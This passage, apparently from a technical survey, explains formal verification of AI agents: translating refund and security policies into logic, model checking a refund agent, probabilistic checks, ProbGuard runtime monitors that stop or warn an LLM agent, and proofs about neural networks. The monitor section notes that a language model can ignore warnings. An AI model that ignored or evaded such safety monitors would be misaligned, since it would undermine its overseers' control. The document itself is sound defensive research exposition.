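**Review by people.** Few people who understand a refund policy can read temporal logic, so Quansah and Bonnah have a language model explain each formula in English, using the definitions from the vocabulary step. The explanation can itself be wrong, or can obscure the flaw that the reviewer should notice. Singh and colleagues tested a similar automated check, in which a program translates the formula back into English and compares the result with the original. It scored 0.578, barely better than guessing. Quansah and Bonnah's restricted English is clumsier to read, but a fixed program can produce it directly from the formula, so it can't obscure anything in the formula. The shop could also show the reviewer a few short traces, such as one confirmation followed by two refunds, and ask which the policy allows.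 When there are few rules, people can read all of them, as they do for the guard in *LEANGUARD* (2026).

### Rules that hold because nothing happens

The refund rule is an implication, so it holds on every trace that contains no refund. Logicians say the rule holds *vacuously* on these traces. This is harmless when a customer declines and the agent pays nothing.

A proof of the rule is dangerous if "refund" is never true because of a mistranslation. Suppose the translation ties the word to an event called "refund approved", but the shop's software only records "refund sent". A model checker will then prove the rule for every run, including runs in which the agent pays people who never confirmed. The solver checks above would not detect this, because the formula itself is sensible and the fault is in how it connects to the system. An engineer can detect the problem by using the verifier to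 check a second statement, "always not refund". If that also holds, the rule was proved only because "refund" is never true.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) describe a case of vacuous truth in a real security rule at Amazon Web Services (AWS), where they did the work. The rule requires logging for all methods in a stage of an API gateway, a component that receives requests from outside and passes them on. A language model wrote ten drafts, which fell into groups of four, three, two and one. The drafts in the largest group meant "if the stage has any methods, all of them log", while those in the group of three meant "the stage has at least one method, and all of them log". A stage with no methods configured vacuously satisfies the first version. AWS counts a stage without logging as a violation, so a majority vote would have chosen a formula that misses this violation.

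### Ordering the drafts by strength

Acar and Goldweber instead examine how the drafts relate logically. One formula is stronger than another if it entails the other but the other does not entail it. For instance, "each refund needs its own confirmation" is stronger than "a refund needs some earlier confirmation". Their *entailment graph* has one node for each group of equivalent drafts and an arrow from each group to every weaker group. A solver can draw the whole graph without interpreting the English rule.

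Which formula to pick depends on its use. Let s be the intended meaning of the rule and ctx the background facts.

- A formula c is *sufficient* if c ∧ ctx ⊨ s, so that anything satisfying c also satisfies the rule. Such a formula is safe to enforce.
- It is *necessary* if s ∧ ctx ⊨ c, so that c claims no more than the rule guarantees. Such a formula is safe to rely on.

Neither the shop nor its bookkeeping software needs an exact translation of the refund rule. The shop enforces the rule, so it needs a sufficient formula, which is true only if the rule was kept. The software is built on the assumption that the agent kept the rule, so it needs a necessary formula, which is true whenever the rule was kept.

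Acar and Goldweber's main example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." They consider five readings.

1. *Certificate and token*: every request uses mutual TLS, a protocol in which client and server show each other certificates, and also carries a signed token that authorises payments.
2. *Certificate and address*: every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved network address.
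3. *Certificate*: every request uses mutual TLS.
4. *Credential*: every request carries some valid credential, such as a key, a token or a certificate.
5. *Credential on arrival*: every request that actually reaches the service carries a valid credential.

"Certificate and token" and "certificate and address" each entail "certificate", but neither entails the other. "Certificate" entails "credential", which entails "credential on arrival".

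Suppose the service handles card payments on an open network, under an industry standard that requires proof of authorisation for payments specifically. One search looks for the weakest sufficient formula and starts at the top. It skips "certificate and address", because on an open network some legitimate requests come from addresses outside any approved list. No real configuration could satisfy that formula, so it would be sufficient only vacuously. "Certificate and token" is sufficient, so the search next tests whether it can be weakened to "certificate". If u is the stronger formula and v the weaker, this step would add the cases v ∧ ¬u, in which every request has a certificate but at least one lacks a token. A language model, which the paper calls the *oracle*, judges whether these extra cases still satisfy the rule. It answers no because the standard requires proof of authorisation,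 so the search stops.

A second search looks for the strongest necessary formula, starting from the weakest. At each step the oracle judges whether the rule guarantees what the stronger formula would add, written v → u. It accepts "credential on arrival", then "credential", "certificate" and finally "certificate and token". Both searches end at this last formula, so the sentence has one meaning in this setting. In other settings, they end at different formulas.

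| Setting | Weakest sufficient | Strongest necessary | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network | certificate and token | certificate and token | nothing |
| Trusted internal network, no outside standard | credential | credential on arrival | whether a service with no traffic yet must already check credentials |
| Two independent layers required | certificate and token, or certificate and address | certificate | whether some other second layer would do |

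The gap is a formula that is true in exactly the cases that satisfy the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. The policy's owner can read it as a question to settle. In the second row, the gap describes a new service that has no credential checks and has not yet received any requests.

Every case that v allows is either one that u already allowed or an addition, so if u is sufficient, the search needs to check only the additions. Acar and Goldweber used this argument to prove both searches correct and checked the proofs in Lean. They also showed that if the oracle wrongly rejects a step towards a weaker formula, the search ends with a formula that is stricter than necessary, and that only a wrongly accepted step can let a violation through.

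### How well the graph works

Acar and Goldweber tried the method on 64 safety rules for AWS. For 44 of them, all ten drafts were equivalent, so there was nothing to choose between, and the method could not detect a misreading that the drafts shared. They compared methods on the other 20 rules, deploying real configurations to find out what each rule permits.

| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every draft |
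|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest group of equivalent drafts | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent draft | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same oracle, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row is the most informative. The same language model judged each draft as a whole, and with perfect answers it would have arrived at the same formulas as the graph. Instead it was unsafe in 25 per cent of cases and rejected everything in another 30 per cent, so the model seems to be much better at judging a small difference between two formulas than at judging an entire formula against a sentence. Although the graph method had no unsafe results in 20 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the difference between none and two could easily be chance. Safety alone is also easy to achieve, since requiring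 all ten drafts at once is about as safe as a selection can be, but doing so may block legitimate configurations. The 18 exact matches are therefore better evidence for the method than the absence of unsafe results.

A larger trial used the original rules and altered versions of them, and produced 152 statements on which the drafts disagreed. A language model flagged 13 of the graph's selections as suspect, which the researchers then inspected by hand. Three were unsafe because the oracle had accepted a step it should have refused. In two of these, the selected formula accepted "enabled" in lower case for a setting that turns on encryption only when written "ENABLED". The other ten came from sets of drafts in which no draft was sufficient. The method should have reported this, but the program started from the strongest drafts without checking them and returned a formula that was too weak.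 Acar and Goldweber count these ten as abstentions, which gives 149 safe results out of 152. Counting the formulas the program actually returned gives 139. Nobody inspected the unflagged selections, so the oracle's errors may have caused more than three unsafe results.

The method still depends heavily on the language model, which writes the drafts, compiles the background and answers the question at every step. In the larger trial the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, also flagged the suspects, so one misreading could pass through every stage. For the 20 expert-judged cases, Acar and Goldweber formalised as much of the background as they could and had a solver re-examine the 30 steps that the oracle had accepted. The solver confirmed 22, refuted one and could not decide the other seven because the facts they depended on existed only in English. Their payment example also contains a doubtful step.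 The policy requires two independent layers, and the oracle accepts that certificates are necessary, but a signed token combined with an approved address would also make two layers, so a customer could not safely assume that every request has a certificate.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon already sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses this kind of translation to compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025) describes its two stages. In the first, a language model turns the policy into formal rules, which people can inspect and correct. In the second, which runs whenever the chatbot answers, language models several times translate the question and answer into the vocabulary of these rules. A solver checks whether the translations are equivalent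 and, if they are, whether the answer follows from the policy. If the shop's agent tells a customer that a 40-day-old order qualifies for a refund but the policy allows only 30 days, the solver can show that the answer conflicts with the policy and identify the rule it breaks.

Bayless and colleagues report soundness above 99 per cent, meaning that their system very rarely declared an answer valid when it did not follow from the policy. This figure does not measure overall accuracy, since a system could reach it while withholding approval from many good answers. False approvals are the right thing to count for a shop that would rather send a doubtful answer to staff than give a customer a wrong one. However, the check applies only to what the agent tells the customer. An agent can give a valid answer about refunds and then call the refund tool with the wrong amount.

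## Checking a model of the system against its requirements

To check what an agent does as well as what it tells the customer, an engineer describes every step the agent and its tools can take. A model checker then searches all the runs this description allows.

### How the search works

A *state* gives a value to every variable in the system model, and a *transition* is a possible step from one state to another. The model checker keeps a list of the states it has reached, beginning with the starting state. For each state on the list, it works out every transition from that state and adds any new states to the list. It stops when a transition breaks the requirement or when no transition leads to a new state.

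The shop's repaired refund tool works only after the customer has confirmed. The stricter rule requires a separate confirmation for every refund. To check whether the tool also satisfies this rule, the engineer's search needs to track three facts about an order: whether the agent has looked it up, whether the customer has ever confirmed, and whether there is a confirmation that no refund has used yet.

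1. All three facts start as false. The only useful call is the lookup, which leads to a second state.
2. The agent can now ask for confirmation. A no changes nothing, and a yes leads to a third state, where all three facts are true.
3. The agent can now pay. This uses up the confirmation and leads to a fourth state.
4. In the fourth state the refund tool still works, because the customer did confirm at some point. The agent can pay again, which breaks the rule.

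The model checker returns this run as a counterexample: lookup, confirmation, refund, refund. Suppose the engineer changes the tool so that it deletes the confirmation whenever it pays a refund. Paying now leads back to the second state, and the search ends after three states without finding a violation. Conversations between the customer and the agent could go on forever, in infinitely many ways, but every step starts from one of these three states, so the result covers every conversation.

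A liveness property such as "every confirmed refund eventually goes out" needs a different search, because no single step violates it. The model checker searches for a loop that the system can repeat forever while a refund is still due. It finds one here, since nothing in the system model stops the agent from looking up the same order endlessly. The engineer can rule out that loop with a *fairness assumption*, for instance that the agent doesn't repeat a lookup forever, but the proof then doesn't cover an agent that does.

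### State explosion

Each order needs three yes-or-no variables, so ten orders need thirty, which have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. A model checker that generates states only as it reaches them avoids most of these. In the repaired system each order has three reachable states, so ten orders have 3¹⁰ = 59,049, but twenty have about 3.5 billion. This exponential growth, known as *state explosion*, is the main obstacle to model checking.

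*Symbolic* model checkers store a formula that describes a set of states instead of storing them one by one. For each order in the repaired system, the reachable states are those where "confirmed" implies "looked up" and where "confirmed" and "unused" have the same truth value. Twenty copies of that short condition describe all 3.5 billion states. The model checker computes a formula for the states reachable in one step, combines it with its current formula, and repeats this until the formula stops changing. Many tools hold the formulas as binary decision diagrams, graphs that store identical parts only once. The size of a diagram depends heavily on the ordering of its variables, and for some systems every ordering gives an enormous diagram. An engineer can also use a solver to look for a violation within, say, fifty steps, but finding none doesn't rule out a violation at a later step.

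*Abstraction* removes detail that is irrelevant to the requirement. A refund can be any of thousands of amounts, but the shop's rule depends only on whether the amount exceeds what the customer agreed to. If orders don't affect one another, the engineer can also check a single order and apply the result to all of them.

An abstraction is safe for this purpose if it is an *over-approximation*, meaning it allows every run of the detailed model and perhaps some extra runs. If no run of the abstract model breaks a safety rule, no run of the detailed model does either. A counterexample is less reliable, because it may be one of the extra runs. For example, if the engineer drops the "looked up" fact, the model checker may report that the agent can ask for confirmation before it has found the order, which the real tools don't permit. The engineer then has to restore some detail and run the check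 again.

### Agents with explicit beliefs and plans

The system model of the refund agent leaves out how the agent makes its decisions. Some agents make their decisions by running a short program, which a model checker can also examine. *Belief-desire-intention* programs are the best-known kind. The philosopher Michael Bratman described people as planners who have beliefs about the world, desires, and intentions that they actually pursue. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) recounts how Rao and Georgeff turned this account into a formal logic that many programming languages follow. A "belief" in such a program is an entry in a data store, and the entry may be wrong. A plan has a trigger, a condition on the beliefs, and a list of actions. For example, when a customer requests a refund, the agent calls the refund tool if the store contains a confirmation.

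In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues check the decision-making code itself, so there is no separate description of the agent that could differ from the code. Their model checker, AJPF, extends NASA's Java PathFinder, which runs a program on a modified virtual machine and goes back at each branch to try the alternatives. The agent's surroundings still need a description, which Dennis and colleagues keep deliberately crude. Whenever the agent acts, the test environment can supply any combination of the inputs that the engineers have listed, including combinations that make no physical sense. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that checking the code this way happens offline, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

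The requirement also changes from "nothing bad ever happens" to "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". A proof then covers the agent's choices given its information, but not their effects. The engineer can therefore promise less, though people usually judge a human pilot's decisions in the same way.

The main case study concerns satellites that have to take up positions in a formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes with two fuel lines each, and its program must switch lines if one ruptures. Dennis and colleagues obtained these results on a laptop:

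| Property | Faults allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and the manoeuvre succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | none | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, if switching fuel lines also works and the fault never forces the satellite to abort | one thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| If planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding the position or that a thruster is broken | three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

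The program had already been tested in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware faults, and on physical test satellites. The model checker still found that it had no plan for a thruster that failed after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or for one that broke again after a repair, so the team added plans for both. These discoveries are better evidence for the method than the proofs are, because they show that it catches timing mistakes that testers miss. However, when the team tried to prove the second property with faults in all three thrusters, the search became too large to finish in reasonable time.

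The proofs also depend on formulas that people wrote. A coordinating program, which controls no satellite itself, assigns the positions in the formation. One of its properties, stated in English, is that it never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. The printed formula rules out only assigning a satellite to all three positions, left, middle and right, so a program that assigned it to both left and middle would satisfy the formula.

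An engineer has to add assumptions to draw conclusions about the world, but can at least list them. For example, Dennis and colleagues prove that a rescue robot will find a person buried under rubble, provided that its sensors and motors work and the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person could keep moving out of the square the robot is about to search.

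AJPF is poorly suited to checking timing or large systems. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, used it on a platoon, in which vehicles follow one another closely behind a human-driven leader. AJPF took about 12 hours to prove that if a vehicle never believes it has the leader's agreement to join, it never starts to change lane to do so. For timing, they built a simplified model of a leader and three followers by hand and gave it to another model checker, Uppaal, which proved in under three seconds that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The two results can be combined because the check of the code allows messages to arrive after any delay, including the delays that really occur. The hand-built model is the weak point, and Kamali and colleagues tested it by extracting formulas from it and verifying these on the code. They also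 had to leave the two procedures for communication delays out of the program, because AJPF could not verify anything with them included. One of these procedures dissolves the platoon when the delay is too long.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a much smaller application, in which a robot that inspects nuclear sites has a safety agent with a single plan, to stop if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. AJPF doesn't handle explicit times, so "stop immediately" became "eventually believe it has stopped", which is far too weak for a moving robot. The property may also be vacuously true. The test environment printed in the paper supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close", and if the full environment does the same, the property holds because its trigger never occurs. In laboratory tests, which are firmer evidence, the robot stopped every time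 it detected an obstacle within the limit.

### Knowledge and strategy

With several agents, an engineer may also want to verify what each can know and what they can achieve together. In a logic of knowledge, an agent knows φ if φ is true in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. The shop could require that whenever the refund agent pays, it knows the customer has confirmed. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formula can express that a group has a strategy that guarantees an outcome whatever everyone else does, so the shop could check that a customer and a dishonest employee together cannot force a second refund. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a symbolic model checker that handles both kinds of property and can generate counterexamples. According to *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*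 (2022), checking ATL takes polynomial time if every agent sees the whole state. It is harder if agents see only part of the state and remember nothing, and no algorithm can do it for partial views in general. An extension, *MCMAS-SLK* (2014), covers *strategy logic*, which can express that no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium). *ATL*AS* (2025) presents the first tool for ATL's more expressive relative, ATL*, on infinite runs.

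### Probabilities

All these methods treat a possible violation as a violation, however unlikely. A shop that cannot rule out an early refund may still want to show that early refunds are rare.

A *Markov chain* consists of states, a starting state and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, which add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, can then express a limit. "The probability of reaching a bad state is at most p" becomes

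P≤p [eventually bad].

Suppose that the refund agent's lookup fails with probability 0.1. After a failure, the agent refunds without confirmation with probability 0.02 and otherwise tries the lookup again. After a successful lookup, it follows the rule. Let x be the probability that the conversation ends in an unconfirmed refund. The agent gets there only if the lookup fails, and then either by paying at once or by returning to the start, where the probability is x again:

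x = 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98x).

This gives 0.902x = 0.002, so x is about 0.0022. If the shop tolerates at most 0.005, the system satisfies the requirement. A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and programs such as PRISM and Storm solve them together.

If the agent really pays after a failure with probability 0.2 instead of 0.02, the equation becomes x = 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8x), and x is about 0.022. In 10,000 conversations, the shop should expect about 217 unconfirmed refunds instead of 22. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the proof gives an accurate result only if the probabilities in it are accurate.

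Such probabilities are hard to estimate precisely. If one of the shop's fifty failed lookups was followed by an unconfirmed refund, the natural estimate is 0.02, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.107. At the upper end, x would be about 0.012, more than twice the shop's limit. One remedy is to replace each uncertain probability with a range and compute the worst case. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) includes models with such ranges, called *uncertain* Markov models, among the field's recent extensions.

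In a *Markov decision process*, the agent can choose among actions in each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A *policy* fixes these choices, which turns the process into a Markov chain. If the shop knows nothing about what the agent does after a failed lookup, it can treat "pay" and "try again" as open choices and compute the highest probability under any policy. This is 0.1, reached when the agent always pays after a failure. This upper bound requires no estimate of the agent's behaviour, but it is about 45 times higher than 0.0022.

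### Where the numbers come from

If an agent has an explicit program, the chain can be generated from it. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes automatically translating belief-desire-intention agents into PRISM models, which the agents can query while running to predict the consequences of their choices.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model as the policy in a Markov decision process. The language model chooses each action from the current state alone, and the model checker Storm checks the resulting Markov chain against PCTL formulas. The chain reflects the language model's choices, but the environment's probabilities are still assumed, and most deployed agents also use the conversation history.

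Another option is to check the text a language model generates. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), so a model checker can use these probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PCTL to generated text, and *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the same logic to measure how readily a model can reach harmful output. State explosion is severe here because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens, and a model checker can explore only a small part of them. Researchers usually sample from the rest, which gives a statistical answer instead of a proof.

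### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns the chain from recordings of an agent at work. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. A program uses these facts to convert each recording into a sequence of states, then counts the transitions. Of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen", 31 lead to a state where the stove is on, which gives a probability of about 0.17. For each state, PRISM computes the probability that the robot will stay safe from then on. When this probability falls below a threshold during a task, the monitor either stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt.

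The household experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, in a simulator.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warns below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Dantas and colleagues support runtime monitoring with evidence that warnings cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds. However, nearly every run without a monitor was either unsafe or complete, while about 38 per cent of runs with warnings seem to have been neither, so the monitor mostly turned unsafe runs into unfinished ones. Warnings also can't guarantee safety, because the language model can ignore them, whereas a shield would block the action.

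Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. In all seven scenarios the alarm came before the violation, by as much as 38.66 seconds. The longest warning required a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive in a separate test. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, which would often be too late to brake.

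Each chain came from only 30 recordings. Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving chains would need between 185 and 1,016 recordings for 95 per cent confidence that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000, for a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once. They say they were testing whether the warnings are useful, not certifying the chains. An error of 0.1 may be acceptable for a robot that is unsafe in 40 per cent of runs, but it is far too large for the refund agent, whose risk is 0.0022. The number of recordings needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so rare failures need the most recordings to measure.

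With so few recordings, the estimates depend heavily on how unseen events are treated. Suppose thirty recordings of the refund agent contain three failed lookups, each followed by another try. Plain counting gives an unconfirmed refund a probability of zero, so the chain looks perfectly safe. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every transition that is possible in principle. The same method would estimate the refund agent's chance of paying after a failed lookup as (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.2, ten times the 0.02 assumed earlier.

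More recordings reduce this kind of error, but they don't help if the states leave out something important. Suppose the refund agent pays without confirmation with probability 0.02 after a first failed lookup and 0.5 after any later one. A chain with a single state for "lookup failed" averages the two, so its estimate of the risk after any failure is about 0.07, however much data it has. The true risk after a second failure is about 0.53, but a monitor set to warn at 0.1 would give no warning. The engineer can fix this by adding the number of failures to the state, but must first suspect that it matters, and every added fact multiplies the states and leaves fewer recordings for each.

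## Proving properties of neural networks

A Markov chain learned from recordings describes only what an agent has tended to do. The neural network that makes the agent's decisions is a fixed mathematical function after training. A verifier can therefore use the network's weights as the system model and reason about every input in a region, including inputs that were never recorded.

Suppose the shop screens refund requests with a small network that reads two numbers, the amount and the age of the order, and returns a fraud score. The shop wants every request for less than £20 on an order less than 30 days old to score below 0.5. Tests can only sample amounts and ages, but a verifier has to answer for all of them at once:

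for every x in D, does f(x) satisfy P?

Here f is the network, D is the region of inputs and P is the condition on the output. (If some inputs are fixed and the others left free, the same question can also help to explain a decision.)

Most research has dealt with one version of this question, *robustness*. Here D contains every input within a small distance ε of a given one, for example all images that differ from a photograph by at most 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. P requires the network to give all of them the same label. Interest in robustness grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a well-trained image classifier give a wrong answer.

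### Exact encoding and Reluplex

Most verifiers work best on networks of *ReLU units*. Such a unit forms a weighted sum z of its inputs, including a constant, and outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The unit is active and outputs z if z is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If an engineer knew which units were active, the whole network would reduce to linear arithmetic, which computers handle easily.

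The engineer can describe the network to a solver exactly, with one linear equation for each weighted sum and one choice for each unit:

(z ≥ 0 and output = z) or (z < 0 and output = 0).

The engineer then adds the region D and the opposite of P, and an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves the property.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made it practical to prove properties of networks with a few hundred units. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It temporarily lets a unit's input and output violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only if the unit keeps needing repair, so it can skip this step for many units.

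Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. One property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

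### Why the problem is NP-complete

ReLU units can encode logic puzzles. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 if it is true. A network that adds up one such unit per clause returns 0 exactly when every clause is true. Its inputs could also lie between 0 and 1, but a second output can detect this by adding up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, since this term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. So if a verifier can decide whether both outputs can be 0 at once, it can decide whether all the clauses can be true together.

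This puzzle is the best-known NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would give us such a method.

Worst-case difficulty is a poor predictor of how long a particular check will take. One benchmark in the competition consists of 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. Its designer knows the right answers in advance, so can catch faulty verifiers. Three of the seven tools solved all 100 in 2025. A fourth, PyRAT, found all 50 solutions where one existed but could prove only 9 of the 50 cases where none did. Proofs are harder because they have to cover every input, whereas a tool can find a counterexample with one lucky guess.

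### Bound propagation

*Bound propagation* works through a network layer by layer, computing a range guaranteed to contain each unit's output. These ranges are enough for many proofs, which don't need an exact answer.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and suppose the engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. (In fact y is the size of x without its sign, so it never exceeds 1.)

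1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 2.

The proof fails because 2 is greater than 1.5, although there is no counterexample. The last step adds two maxima that can't occur together, because one unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, and they don't capture such connections between units.

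*Linear* bound propagation keeps the connection by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a number. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining its values at the two ends, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels, giving y ≤ 1, which proves the property immediately.

Straight lines can also be too loose. The function

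y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose the engineer wants to prove y ≤ 0.6. The verifier can use the same upper line for ReLU(x). Because the other unit is subtracted, it needs a line that stays below that unit's output, and any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 will do. The best choice is α = 0.25, which gives y ≤ 0.75, still too high.

### Branch-and-bound

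*Branch-and-bound* divides the region when the bounds are too loose and tries again on each part. In the first example, simple intervals are enough after one split on the sign of x.

- If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

The two halves cover the whole region, so y never exceeds 1.5. The same split also resolves the second example. When x is negative, both units output 0. When x is positive, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and choosing α = 0.5 for the other unit gives y ≤ 0.5.

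In a larger network, the verifier picks a unit that could be either active or inactive, considers both cases, and keeps splitting every case it can't yet prove. Once it has fixed the state of every unit, the network is linear and the remaining question is easy to answer. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

Verification time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose the network has n inputs, each with its own pair of units as in the first example, and y is the sum of all the pairs. The engineer wants to prove that y is at most n + 0.5. Interval bounds give 2n, and each split on the sign of an input lowers the bound by only 1. The verifier therefore has to split on every input in every branch, which makes 2ⁿ cases, the same growth as in state explosion. Linear bounds would prove the property for this network without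 any splits, but since the general problem is NP-complete, any fast method probably fails on some networks.

Some hard verification problems are easy to make. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one in which more units could be either active or inactive. On a 2025 benchmark made partly of such rewritten networks, the competition's winner solved 171 of 220 instances and the next best tool solved 77.

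That winner, α,β-CROWN, combines both methods. The α stands for adjustable slopes like the one above, which it tunes automatically, and the β for feeding the results of earlier splits back into the bounds. NeuralSAT instead uses a technique from logic solvers. When it rules out a combination of active and inactive units, it records the reason so that it can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

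### What current verifiers can prove

The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, which fewer participants had voted to include. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it ran out of time, but lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. On a benchmark of twelve control problems, the tool CORA got eleven right and one wrong, which gave it −40 points and a score of zero.

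α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. It had won every year since 2021, as its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, point out. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95 per cent. However, 1,080 of those instances came from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, all of which it solved. Without them the share is 92 per cent.

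| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

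Size alone doesn't determine difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has only eighteen instances, and some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude cases that simple linear bounds could prove, so their percentages describe hard cases rather than a typical sample.

The organisers presented the 2026 results in July. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen tools and a larger regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but never splits the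 problem into subproblems, came ninth.

The networks themselves also pay a price for being provable. Designers can train a classifier so that a verifier can handle it more easily, and Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one of them labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both correct and robust for 66.0 per cent, with changes of up to 2 steps out of 255. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95 per cent accuracy on this dataset. When the permitted change rose to 8 steps, a network trained for it managed 57.2 per cent accuracy and 35.5 per cent proved. (For some requirements, designers can avoid the proof by adding a constraint layer that forces the output to comply.)

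A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but α,β-CROWN proved only 60.3 per cent of its answers. The verifier reached the 1,000-second limit on another 14.3 per cent of the test images. The wider network may be as robust as the narrower one but harder to check.

### Contradictory proofs and rounding

The penalty for wrong answers works only if somebody can show that an answer is wrong. The organisers can check a counterexample, but they have nothing to check when a tool reports that it has proved a property. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

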